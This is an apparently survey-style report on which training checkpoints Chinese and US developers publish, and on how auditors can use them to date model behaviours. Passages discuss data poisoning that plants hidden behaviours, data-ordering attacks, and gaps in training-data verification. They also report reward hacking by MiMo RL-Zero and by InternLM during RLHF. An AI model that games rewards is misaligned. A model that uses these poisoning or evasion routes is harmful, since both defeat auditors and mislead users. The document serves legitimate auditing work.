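InternLM's model card lists InternLM2-Base as the starting point for the 20B SFT checkpoint. The 7B models follow the same pattern. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how cooperation changes along the 7B chain and used the correct parent, internlm2-base-7b.

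The right baseline for InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT is InternLM2-Base-7B, because the SFT model never went through the enhancement training that plain InternLM2-7B received. Suppose plain InternLM2-7B answers a certain kind of chemistry question well and the SFT model does not. An auditor who assumes the SFT model was fine-tuned from plain InternLM2-7B will conclude that fine-tuning damaged its chemistry, but it may never have had the skill. The mistake is easy to make because InternLM recommends plain InternLM2 for most applications and gives it the simpler name.

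The pattern doesn't hold at the smallest size, 1.8B, where InternLM's documentation lists only three models and the SFT checkpoint comes from plain InternLM2-1.8B. InternLM describes that model as a highly adaptable starting point, in almost the same words it uses for the Base versions of the larger models, so the same name may refer to different stages at different sizes.

Even when a checkpoint is compared with the right parent, the difference doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of SFT or RLHF. Cai and colleagues included some long pre-training documents in both stages to preserve the models' ability to handle long text. They also ran RLHF in three rounds, and after each one they looked for ways the model had learned to get high scores without giving better answers. They found that 20 to 100 new preference pairs were enough to largely stop each such behavior. An outsider who compares the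 SFT checkpoint with the final model can't see habits that appeared in one round and disappeared in the next.

### MiMo-7B: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together and apart

Xiaomi published a family of checkpoints that covers post-training, as StepFun's covers mid-training. *MiMo* (2025) describes two ways of post-training the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one without.

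```
MiMo-7B-Base
├─ RL ─> MiMo-7B-RL-Zero
├─ SFT, 500,000 examples ─> MiMo-7B-SFT
│  └─ RL ─> MiMo-7B-RL
└─ SFT, 6 million examples ─> (unpublished)
   └─ RL ─> MiMo-7B-RL-0530
```

Three pairs of checkpoints each isolate one training stage. Base and SFT differ by fine-tuning, which includes whatever the model picked up from the unnamed teacher models that generated some of the examples. SFT and RL differ by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems that a program can check. Base and RL-Zero differ by reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also allows this last comparison, but DeepSeek published no matching SFT checkpoint.

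The model card, Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-Base*, gives the following scores. AIME is the mathematics contest from the R1-Zero results, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 24.3 | 32.9 |
| RL-Zero | 56.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| RL | 68.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

On AIME 2024, fine-tuning alone adds 25.8 points to the base model's score, and RL alone adds 23.5. Together they add 35.3 points, less than the 49 or so one might expect if the two stages had taught the model different things. Either stage can therefore supply much of what the other contributes.

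An auditor who compares successive checkpoints will credit an improvement to the first stage that produced it, even if a later stage could have produced it too. With only Base, SFT and RL, the auditor would find that fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. That is a correct account of how Xiaomi made this model, but RL-Zero shows that RL could have produced most of the improvement without fine-tuning. The same could be true of an unwanted behaviour, so a company that removed the suspect fine-tuning examples and kept the RL might get the behaviour back.

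Some of RL-Zero's improvement is only a matter of format. Xiaomi observed that, in the first steps, the model mainly learned to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. An auditor should therefore give the base a few examples of the expected format before comparing the two. (Xiaomi's card also lists a jump from 37.4 to 93.6 on the MATH500 test, but 37.4 is the score that the report gives elsewhere for the base on the larger MATH test with four worked examples, so the two figures may not be comparable.)

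Other models also had some influence on RL-Zero. In the last stage of pre-training, about 10% of the data was answers written by reasoning models. The report's training schedule gives this stage about 2 trillion tokens, so roughly 200 billion would be such answers. If RL-Zero checks its own work in a particular way, it may have learned this from those answers rather than during RL. Xiaomi also used an SFT version of MiMo to remove easy problems before RL, but this affected only which problems were used in training.

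Xiaomi noticed that a model trained by RL straight from the base tends to exploit the mathematics reward in unintended ways. Late in that run, which produced RL-Zero, programming scores kept rising while mathematics scores wavered and fell. The run that produced RL started from the SFT model and improved on both. An auditor could look for traces of reward hacking in both checkpoints. If only RL-Zero has them, fine-tuning first probably helped to prevent the behaviour, although the two runs may also differ in length.

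MiMo-7B-RL-0530, an update from the end of May 2025, is easy to misread. Xiaomi's *MiMo* collection contains only one SFT model, and its scores match the version with 500,000 examples. Xiaomi made the update from a different SFT model, trained on 6 million examples, which it did not publish. An auditor who compares the public SFT model with RL-0530 sees AIME 2024 rise from 58.7 to 80.1 and may credit RL with all 21.4 points. According to Xiaomi's report, the unpublished SFT model already scored 68.3. The larger fine-tuning dataset was therefore responsible for 9.6 points, nearly half the improvement. (Xiaomi also allowed the update longer answers in the test, which may account for some of the rest.)

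### Seed-OSS: a base model with a control

ByteDance released Seed-OSS-36B in August 2025 with two base models, one pre-trained with synthetic instruction data (artificially generated tasks and answers) and one without. The team wanted to give researchers the choice because such data may affect research on post-training, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025).

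```
Pre-training, 12T tokens
├─ with synthetic instruction data ─> Seed-OSS-36B-Base
│  └─ post-training ─> Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct
└─ without it ─> Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn
```

Neither base model was trained from the other. They share a developer, size and architecture, and the stated difference between them is one kind of data, so one can serve as a control for the other. An auditor can compare them to see whether a behaviour came from ordinary text or from instructions mixed into pre-training, which can't be learned by comparing a base model with its chat model.

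The model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), reports these scores:

| Benchmark | With synthetic data | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.7 | 61.3 | +20.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 80.6 | 74.6 | +6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.1 | 60.4 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.8 | 75.6 | +1.2 |
| AGIEval, English (exams) | 70.7 | 70.1 | +0.6 |
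| BBH (reasoning) | 87.7 | 87.2 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.1 | 81.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.9 | 84.8 | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 31.7 | 35.2 | −3.5 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 3.5 points is about seven questions. The gap on MATH is far too large to be due to which questions happened to be chosen, but it is oddly specific to that benchmark. Seed1.6-Base, another ByteDance model, beats Seed-OSS-36B-Base on the other ten benchmarks in the table but loses to it on MATH. The synthetic data probably contained a lot of material resembling MATH problems, so an auditor might reasonably doubt that the model became 20 points better at mathematics in general.

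Suppose Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct refuses more requests about China than about foreign countries. If the ordinary base already shows this tendency and woSyn doesn't, the synthetic instructions are the likely source. If both bases show it, it more likely comes from the rest of the pre-training text. If neither does, it became visible in post-training. An auditor with only the ordinary base could not tell the first two cases apart.

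The control is limited because ByteDance has not disclosed where in pre-training the two runs diverged, how much synthetic data it used, or what text, if any, replaced that data in the other run. If it trained both from random weights, some of the difference between them could be due to chance. An outsider can't resolve this from the data or code. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI releases are, found no training data for Seed-OSS and only the code for running the model.

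The woSyn base also has no chat model, so nobody can tell from ByteDance's files alone whether the synthetic data still matters after post-training. A university group could find out by fine-tuning both bases the same way and testing the resulting models. It could use StepFun's dataset, for example, which is plain text and works with other developers' models.

### What carries over to larger models

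Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as MiMo-7B. Its base model is almost certainly public, because a StepFun comparison table marks some of the base model's scores as StepFun's own measurements, which a competitor could hardly have made without the weights. It is unconfirmed whether Xiaomi also published an SFT or RL-only checkpoint for V2-Flash or the later V2.5.

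Without them, an auditor can use MiMo-7B only to form hypotheses about its larger successors. Those models might well exploit mathematics rewards too, since this depends partly on how easy the rewards are to exploit. It is less safe to assume that fine-tuning and RL will overlap again, because that depends on what the base model could already do and on how Xiaomi post-trained the new model. An auditor of V2-Flash should test for both.

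ByteDance gives scores for Seed1.6-Base, but its Hugging Face page, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS*, listed no Seed1.6 collection in May 2026. Comparing the Seed-OSS pair shows that synthetic instruction data can change a base model a great deal, but not how much of this data ByteDance put into Seed1.6.

All four versions of InternLM2 exist at both 7B and 20B, so an auditor can at least check whether a result holds at both sizes within the family. The 20B model has nearly three times as many parameters, but the gap between 20B and a current flagship is much larger.

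StepFun's case is different because Step-3.5-Flash was its most capable open model when it published the checkpoints, so an auditor did not have to extrapolate from a small research model. NVIDIA's model page *Step 3.7 Flash* describes the successor as built on Step 3.5 Flash with image input added. The right baseline for 3.7 depends on whether StepFun started from the finished 3.5 model or from Midtrain. If it started from Midtrain, any post-training effects found in 3.5 may not apply to 3.7. Comparing the weights, as suggested for Qwen3.6, might show which one StepFun used, provided it kept the same architecture for the text part.

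## Ant Group, Xiaohongshu and Baichuan: checkpoints from within pre-training

StepFun's checkpoints from before and after mid-training show what changed in between, but not when a behaviour appeared during the 17.6 trillion tokens of pre-training. To find that out, an auditor needs a series of checkpoints from pre-training itself, which few developers publish. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pre-training affects fine-tuning, found intermediate checkpoints for only a small subset of language models and called on developers to release more.

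Besides DeepSeek's first general models, at least five Chinese releases come with such snapshots:

| Release | Parameters | Snapshots from pre-training | Licence | Similar series in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2, September 2023 | 7B | From 220 billion to 2.64 trillion tokens | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Skywork-13B, October 2023 | 13B | Yes, spacing unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
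| MAP-Neo, May 2024 | 7B | Yes, spacing unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| dots.llm1 (Xiaohongshu), June 2025 | 142B | Every trillion tokens | MIT | Apparently not |
| Ling-mini-2.0 (Ant Group), 2025 | 16B | At 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion tokens | MIT | No, but checkpoints between stages |

### The two series from 2025

Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, makes the Ling models through a team called inclusionAI. The team's model card, *Ling-mini-2.0*, lists four checkpoints from pre-training along with the final base model. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. Each checkpoint is about 33 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so a single H200 chip can run it.

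Ant's technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), describes pre-training in two halves of 10 trillion tokens each. Mathematics and code made up 32% of the data in the first half and 46% in the second. The 10-trillion-token snapshot is the most useful of the four because it falls exactly where the mix changed.

The step from the last snapshot to the base model is harder to interpret. Ant trained the model on another 150 billion tokens that included longer texts, then on 600 billion that included worked reasoning. Developers normally shrink the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights, towards the end of training. Ant kept it constant and averaged several checkpoints from mid-training instead:

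$$W_{\text{base}} = \sum_j c_j W_j, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The published base therefore doesn't match the model's weights at any one moment in training. If Ant averaged three checkpoints equally, the base would include only a third of the change in weights between the second and the third. A behaviour that came from that change might be too weak in the base for a test to find.

Xiaohongshu, the social media company also called RedNote, released dots.llm1 with 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active for each token. The company pre-trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens, half Chinese and half English. The *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) announced a snapshot for every trillion tokens. The download table on the model card, dots-studio's *dots.llm1.base*, lists only the base and chat models, but the card directs users to a Hugging Face collection for the other checkpoints.

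Xiaohongshu held the learning rate steady for 10 trillion tokens after a short warm-up. Over the next trillion, it cut the rate to a tenth and raised the share of reasoning and knowledge data to 90%, so the snapshots at 10 and 11 trillion tokens should mark almost exactly where this stage starts and ends. If a behaviour appears between them, either the new data or the lower learning rate could have caused it.

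The dots.llm1 series also extends to a chat model. Xiaohongshu's only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 examples, so the chain has no unpublished specialist models or reinforcement learning stages. Such a complete series is unusual for a model of that size, but storing eleven snapshots in 16-bit format would take about 3 terabytes.

### Earlier series, two of them with training data

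Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, announced snapshots of its 7B model in *Baichuan 2* (2023), ending with the finished base model. The token counts of the first and last snapshots are consistent with twelve snapshots spaced 220 billion tokens apart. Each interval would then cover a twelfth of the training, compared with a quarter of pre-training for Ling-mini-2.0.

Two other teams published training text as well as checkpoints. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 13B model that the Chinese company Kunlun trained on more than 3.2 trillion tokens. The team also released over 150 billion tokens of web text, equal to about 5% of the training total. In *MAP-Neo*, Zhang, Qu and Liu (2024), with colleagues from universities and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, document how they prepared their model's pre-training corpus, which they also released. An auditor can search that corpus for the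 likely source of a behaviour, which none of the other releases in the table allows in full.

### What Ant and Xiaohongshu published in 2026

Ant did not repeat the evenly spaced series. For Ling 2.5, from February 2026, inclusionAI's *Ling-2.5* collection listed only the finished trillion-parameter model. In June, the *Ling 2.6* collection had one base model for each of two sizes and no snapshots from pre-training.

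Ant built the Ling 2.6 bases by converting the Ling 2.0 bases to a different attention design and training them on about 9.6 trillion more tokens. An auditor can use the older base as an early snapshot of the newer one, as with DeepSeek's V3-Base and V3.1-Base. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score rose from 20.9 to 38.3 for the trillion-parameter base and from 10.0 to 18.3 for the smaller one, according to inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T-base* and *Ling-2.6-flash-base* cards. The effects of the new attention design and the new data are hard to separate, though extra factual text is the more obvious explanation for better recall of facts.

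For Ling 3.0, also from 2026, inclusionAI published three checkpoints from before post-training at each of two sizes, 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters. One comes after 30 trillion tokens of pre-training, one after mid-training and one after merging, which averages checkpoints. An auditor can therefore separate the effect of mid-training from that of merging, which isn't possible with Ling-mini-2.0. But inclusionAI again published no checkpoints from within the 30 trillion tokens of pre-training.

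Xiaohongshu's latest model is a preview of dots3-note, which also handles images, video and audio. The model card, dots-studio's *dots3-note-prev*, links to the finished preview and a compressed eight-bit copy. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) dates the release to 14 August and adds that the perfect International Mathematical Olympiad score Xiaohongshu reported came from a different branch of the model, which outsiders can't examine.

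### Dating a behaviour to an interval of tokens

Suppose that Ling-mini-2.0 often leaves out a password check when it writes code for one particular company. The auditor gives every snapshot the same half-finished programs and counts how often the check is missing. (As with any base model, the test should be text to continue, and it has to fit into 4,000 tokens.) Here are two hypothetical sets of results:

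| Snapshot | Check missing, sudden change | Check missing, gradual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 2% | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 3% | 12% |
| 15 trillion | 30% | 22% |
| 20 trillion | 31% | 32% |

The sudden change lets the auditor date most of the increase to between 10 and 15 trillion tokens. This rules out post-training, and the worked reasoning that Ant added in mid-training, as the original source. Ant raised the share of mathematics and code at 10 trillion tokens, so careless code in the new mix is an innocent explanation to check first. Gradual growth would point instead to something spread through the whole corpus, or to a skill that the model was still acquiring. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor should run the same programs with other company names. If the check is missing just as often for them, the omission is a general flaw in the model's code and isn't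 specific to one company.

Checkpoints 5 trillion tokens apart can't show whether the jump from 3% to 30% was sudden. It could have happened within a few billion tokens or built up steadily over the whole interval. Snapshots a trillion tokens apart, like those of dots.llm1, would add four points within that interval.

Benchmark scores from a real series show both patterns. *The Fine Line* (2024) gives scores for DeepSeek's 67B model at every 200 billion tokens. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, the model scored 33.3% after 200 billion tokens, 70.2% after 400 billion and 83.3% after 600 billion. It reached 93.7% after the remaining 1.4 trillion tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its score rose much more evenly, from 72.7% to 88.2%. Part of the early jump on ARC-Easy may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, since 33% is not far above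 guessing.

DeepSeek's entire run was 2 trillion tokens, which would fit inside the first interval of Ant's series, so an auditor with snapshots that far apart would have seen neither pattern. A single snapshot can also mislead. The model's score on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell from 57.3% to 51.9% between 600 and 800 billion tokens, then rose to 58.5% at the next snapshot.

### One poisoned batch in five trillion tokens

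Dating is much less helpful if someone has deliberately poisoned the data, meaning that they planted text to teach the model a hidden behaviour. A developer feeds text to the model in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. Ant gives Ling-mini-2.0's batch size as 4,400. If that counts sequences of 4,096 tokens, a batch has about 18 million tokens, and the number of batches between two snapshots is

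$$\frac{5 \times 10^{12}}{4{,}400 \times 4{,}096} \approx 277{,}000$$

The auditor who dates the missing password check to between 10 and 15 trillion tokens has ruled out three quarters of pre-training but still has 277,000 batches to consider. A single poisoned batch would be less than 0.0004% of that interval.

If Ant had saved the weights after every batch and were willing to share them, the auditor could request the checkpoint halfway through the interval, test it, and keep halving the interval. Finding the batch would take 18 or 19 more checkpoints. This would work only if the behaviour appeared all at once and stayed. An attacker could also scatter the poisoned documents over many batches, leaving no single batch to find.

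Xiaohongshu used larger batches, which grew from 64 million to 128 million tokens, and its snapshots are closer together, so consecutive snapshots are only about 7,800 to 15,600 batches apart. Olmo 3's public checkpoints are much closer together, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used some that are just 1,000 batches apart.

The date can also be wrong. A model may be trained on poisoned code in its first 5 trillion tokens but show no sign of it until it can write a working program. The effect of a poisoned batch that comes just after the 10-trillion-token snapshot could fade over the nearly 5 trillion tokens before the next one, so clean results at both snapshots don't prove that the text in between was clean.

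### Why the order of the data matters

To explain a change between two checkpoints, an auditor has to know what data the model was trained on in that interval. Neither checkpoint series from 2025 comes with this information. The European Open Source AI Index found no pre-training data or training code for dots.llm1, and its *Ling* entry, which covers Ling 2.5, records Ant's pre-training datasets as undisclosed. Ant's two percentages for mathematics and code give only a very rough schedule of the data mix. They can suggest an explanation for a change at 10 trillion tokens, but not for one at 15 trillion, where the reported mix stayed the same.

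To work out which documents could have caused a behaviour, an auditor needs the order of the training data as well as the complete corpus. If an auditor found 300 suspicious documents in MAP-Neo's corpus, any that the model was trained on only after the behaviour appeared can't have caused it. Without the order, the auditor can't rule those out and can only list all 300 as candidates.

Training on the same documents in a different order also produces a somewhat different model, because each batch changes the weights from which the next one starts. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit this by rearranging ordinary documents so that training pushes the weights in a chosen direction. An auditor searching the corpus would find nothing wrong, because every document in it would be harmless.

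### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for a developer to go further and prove what it trained on. The developer gives a trusted verifier a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

The developer computes a short code, or hash, from the entire dataset and uses it as the seed for both the random starting weights and the shuffling of the data, so the developer can't choose the order freely. Changing one character of one document would change the order completely. This makes it very hard to invent a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final model.

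The verifier then runs three kinds of check:

1. It measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
2. It tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the text that the developer claims to have just used.
3. It retrains the model over a few chosen intervals and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts a small difference.

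The memorisation check relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in GPT-2, a small model they trained themselves, and in the public Pythia models. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On average, $M$ is highest at the first checkpoint after the model has read the document, then slowly declines. If the developer claims to have used a document in the seventh interval but $M$ doesn't rise there, something is wrong with the transcript. The verifier needs to check only about 1% of the data, which costs roughly 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining is extra.

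In experiments on GPT-2, these checks exposed several ways of cheating. A developer might join the start of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second run was trained on. The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no sign of having memorised the first run's text. Invented checkpoints that smooth over the jump fail the memorisation check, which also catches a developer that skips text it claims to have used. Undisclosed extra text is harder to catch because the verifier doesn't know what to look for, but retraining revealed it even when it made up only 5% of one interval.

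Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra text in a few intervals, and could miss a hidden behaviour planted this way. It therefore can't detect the single poisoned batch either. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the data in advance. The largest model they tested had a billion parameters, although the memorisation pattern got stronger as models grew.

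Public snapshots provide only the checkpoints from the transcript. With Ling-mini-2.0 or dots.llm1, an outsider can measure how far the weights moved between snapshots, but can't rerun the training between them without the data. The outsider also can't rule out that the developer trained on data it never disclosed.

An auditor who already suspects that a particular document was in the training data could still try the memorisation check, looking for the snapshot at which the model suddenly predicts that document better than similar unseen text. This is unlikely to work because the snapshots are so widely spaced. Choi and colleagues saved a GPT-2 checkpoint about every 490 million tokens, while Ant's snapshots are some 10,000 times further apart, so most of the effect could fade before the next one.

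The wide spacing between checkpoints would be a problem even if Ant handed over all its data, because retraining one interval of Ling-mini-2.0 would repeat a quarter of its pre-training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer retrain the chosen interval on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to retrain.

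## What is published and withheld across developers, 2023 to 2026

As of early December 2026, an auditor can download a base model for Tencent's or Ant Group's flagship, but apparently not for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Moonshot's. "Flagship" here means a developer's main large language model with public weights, which excludes Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

Each "none found" entry in the table includes the month of the latest evidence. The last three columns cover any of the developer's models, and most of those listed are older or much smaller than the flagship. A dash means no such checkpoint is known as of 5 December 2026.

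| Developer | Latest flagship | Its base model | RL-only checkpoint | Mid-training or SFT checkpoint | Series from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | None found, October 2026 | R1-Zero, 2025 | DeepSeekMath (SFT), 2024 | DeepSeek LLM, 2023 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, August 2026 | None found, August 2026 | – | – | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | None found, November 2026 | – | – | – |
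| Zhipu | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None found, August 2026 | – | – | – |
| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Ant Group | Ling-2.6-1T, by June 2026 | Yes | – | Ling 3.0 (mid-training), 2026 | Ling-mini-2.0, 2025 |
| StepFun | Step-3.7-Flash, 2026 | Unconfirmed, but yes for 3.5 | – | Step-3.5-Flash (mid-training), 2026 | – |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 | Unconfirmed, but almost certainly yes for V2-Flash | MiMo-7B, 2025 | MiMo-7B (SFT), 2025 | – |
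| Xiaohongshu | dots3-note preview, August 2026 | None found, August 2026 | – | – | dots.llm1, 2025 |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B, August 2025 | Yes, two versions | – | – | – |
| Ai2 (US) | Olmo 3, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, both | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | No | – | – | – |

Zhipu also has a newer model, GLM-5.4, which Willison (2026) had tried by 23 November. Whether it has a public base is unconfirmed. The table leaves out InternLM and Baichuan, whose most useful checkpoints date from 2024 and 2023 respectively.

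### Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Meituan

Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on 20 November 2026. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a finished model, a compressed eight-bit copy, a pre-trained base model, and a document on safety tests and known risks. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Two days earlier, Tencent had released the smaller Hy4 flash, along with its base model.

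Hy4-base may be the strongest base model that anyone can download. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026), an article on a Japanese site that follows open-weight models, reproduces Tencent's scores. On those scores, Hy4-base beats DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base on all 16 tests of knowledge and reasoning, though often by less than a point.

Tencent does not always publish a base model. It released one for Hy3 preview in April 2026, but its model card for *Hy4 Preview* in late August listed only the finished model and an eight-bit copy. Hy4-base is a poor substitute for the preview's own base because Tencent did more pre-training after the preview and added image input, as 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模* (2026) reports. If Hy4-base has a trait that the preview lacks, the trait may come from text added in the later pre-training.

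TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) gives Hy4's licence as Apache 2.0, but Local Model Watch lists the base under Tencent's own licence and names some measurements it skipped for licence reasons. Both could be right if the two files have different terms, so an auditor should read the licence that comes with each file before testing it.

Much less is certain about the other three companies, Baidu, MiniMax and Meituan. Baidu, the search company, kept its models closed for years. By the summer of 2025 it had released the weights of only one series, ERNIE 4.5, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. MiniMax, a start-up, also began with closed models. It published the weights of MiniMax-Text-01 in January 2025 and built later reasoning models on it, so an auditor can at least compare those models with an earlier finished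 one. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Meituan, a delivery company, as one of the firms that moved from applications to training their own models.

It is unconfirmed whether any of the three developers has published a base checkpoint for its flagship model, so they are not counted below as either publishing or withholding one.

### Whether flagship base models became rarer

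People who follow open models closely seem to have stopped expecting base models. In March, Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#19)* that Qwen3.5 came in various sizes, "some of them even with base models". A count is better evidence than this impression.

The count below covers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, the four developers with the best-known flagships. It includes a model only if the developer pre-trained it from scratch or, as with Kimi K2.5, roughly doubled its pre-training. It excludes smaller models such as Moonlight and GLM-4-0414.

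| | Up to July 2025 | August 2025 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base published | DeepSeek LLM, V2 and V3; Qwen2.5; Kimi K2; GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V4 |
| None found | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash; Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8; Kimi K2.5 and K3; GLM-5 |
| Share with a base | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

These four developers published base models for a smaller share of their flagships in the later period. The result doesn't depend much on the counting rule. DeepSeek also published bases for V3.1 and V3.2-Exp, which it made by training V3 further for a comparatively short time, and including them would raise the later share to 3 of 9. But the numbers are small and reflect the decisions of only four companies.

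DeepSeek-V4 is an exception to the trend of withholding flagship base models after mid-2025. V4-Pro-Base, published in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than any base these companies had published before. But DeepSeek published no base for the next generation, V4.1-Flash, five months later.

Among other developers, Tencent, Ant Group and StepFun all published large base models in 2026, so an auditor who wants to study any large Chinese base model has plenty of choice. However, it is difficult to get the base of the specific model a company has decided to use.

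Tencent seems to have had the same difficulty when it looked for rivals to measure itself against. It compared the base of Hy3 preview with those of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, according to DataNorth's *Tencent releases Hy3*. All three were at least nine months old. In November, it compared the finished Hy4 with V4.1-Flash, but Hy4-base with the V4 bases from April. (These tables are not a full list of what was available, since they omit Ant's trillion-parameter base.)

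For small models, the decline in published base versions came later and is less clear. In July 2025, Tencent published pre-trained and finished versions of models at four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (Tencent, 2025). Alibaba kept publishing small base models through Qwen3.5. No later ones have been found, but Alibaba has also released few small models since then.

Other kinds of checkpoint were always rare. The two RL-only models, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, both date from the first half of 2025. At least six Chinese releases from 2023 to 2025 included a series of pre-training snapshots, but no 2026 release is known to have one. In 2026, StepFun and Ant published checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

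### How a survey of releases goes wrong

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints after the finished model. In September 2026, Tencent had published a base for Hy3 preview but none for Hy4 preview, so it could have seemed to be following Moonshot and Zhipu in withholding bases. It had added the Hy4 preview base by late November. StepFun added the earlier checkpoints of Step-3.5-Flash about a month after the finished model. The newest models in the count above have had the least time for such additions, so the recent share may rise a little. But users were still asking for the base of Qwen3-32B some eight months after the model's release.

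A base checkpoint can also be public but hard to find. Tencent released an earlier model, Hunyuan-Large, with the pre-trained, finished and eight-bit checkpoints in a single repository. In *Hello & Congrats from Hugging Face!*, VB, a staff member at the hosting site, asked Tencent to separate them because the arrangement made models harder to discover. A search for repositories with "base" in the name would have missed this one, and would also miss Tencent's small models, which use "Pretrain" instead.

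News reports are an unreliable guide to which checkpoints a developer has published. TechNode's article on Hy4 flash, *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026), mentions that model's base, but its article on the Hy4 weights does not mention the Hy4 base. A reader of both could easily and wrongly infer that only the smaller model had one.

The European Open Source AI Index is wrong about GLM-4.5's base models. Its *GLM* entry, in a version generated on 29 October 2025, reads "No base model weights found" for GLM-4.5. Zhipu had released two base models that July, and its *GLM-4.5* card lists both with download links. The index entry cites that card as its source for the finished model. It also gives a date of June 2024, more than a year before GLM-4.5 came out, so part of the entry may be left over from an older GLM model. Because of this error, the index's other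 negative findings should also be checked, including those on training data for Seed-OSS and dots.llm1.

When an auditor can't find a checkpoint, the report should say where they looked and on what date. "Tencent's model card listed no base for Hy4 preview on 30 August 2026" will stay true even if Tencent uploads one later. Writing "Tencent withheld the base" would assume a decision, when the release may only have been delayed.

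### Why developers might withhold a base model

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have given no known public explanation for the missing base checkpoints of their flagship models. StepFun came closest to addressing the question when it described its fine-tuning dataset as a balance between transparency and commercial interests, but it was discussing data, and it did publish its base checkpoint. Any other account of the companies' reasons is inferred from what they did.

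Developers may withhold base models to limit competition from derivative models. Chinese companies do build on each other's work. Interconnects reports that Skywork stopped pre-training its own models and now fine-tunes those of others, and that critics have accused Huawei of reusing Qwen models without saying so. Withholding the base does little to prevent this, because competitors can build on finished models. Skywork made its OR1 reasoning model from one that DeepSeek had already distilled, and Cursor apparently built Composer 2 on the finished K2.5. Withholding the base may still help somewhat, because a base gives a competitor more freedom to design its own post-training.

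Stock listings are at most a partial explanation for why one or two companies withhold flagship bases. A company seeking investors may want to keep more of its work private, and the timing fits Zhipu, which was considering a listing in the summer of 2025, when it published its last known flagship bases. Hugging Face reports that both Zhipu and MiniMax announced listing plans after releasing their most advanced open models at the end of that year. But Moonshot changed its practice at about the same time as Zhipu without having announced a listing, and Tencent, which has been listed for many years, publishes flagship bases.

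The cost of hosting and documenting a base model is an even less convincing reason to withhold it. Hy4 preview takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*), and a base in the same format would take up about as much again. But DeepSeek published V4-Pro-Base at a similar size, while Alibaba withheld Qwen3-32B-Base, which would be only about 64 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A base also seems to need little documentation, since DeepSeek's readme for V3.2-Exp-Base is almost empty.

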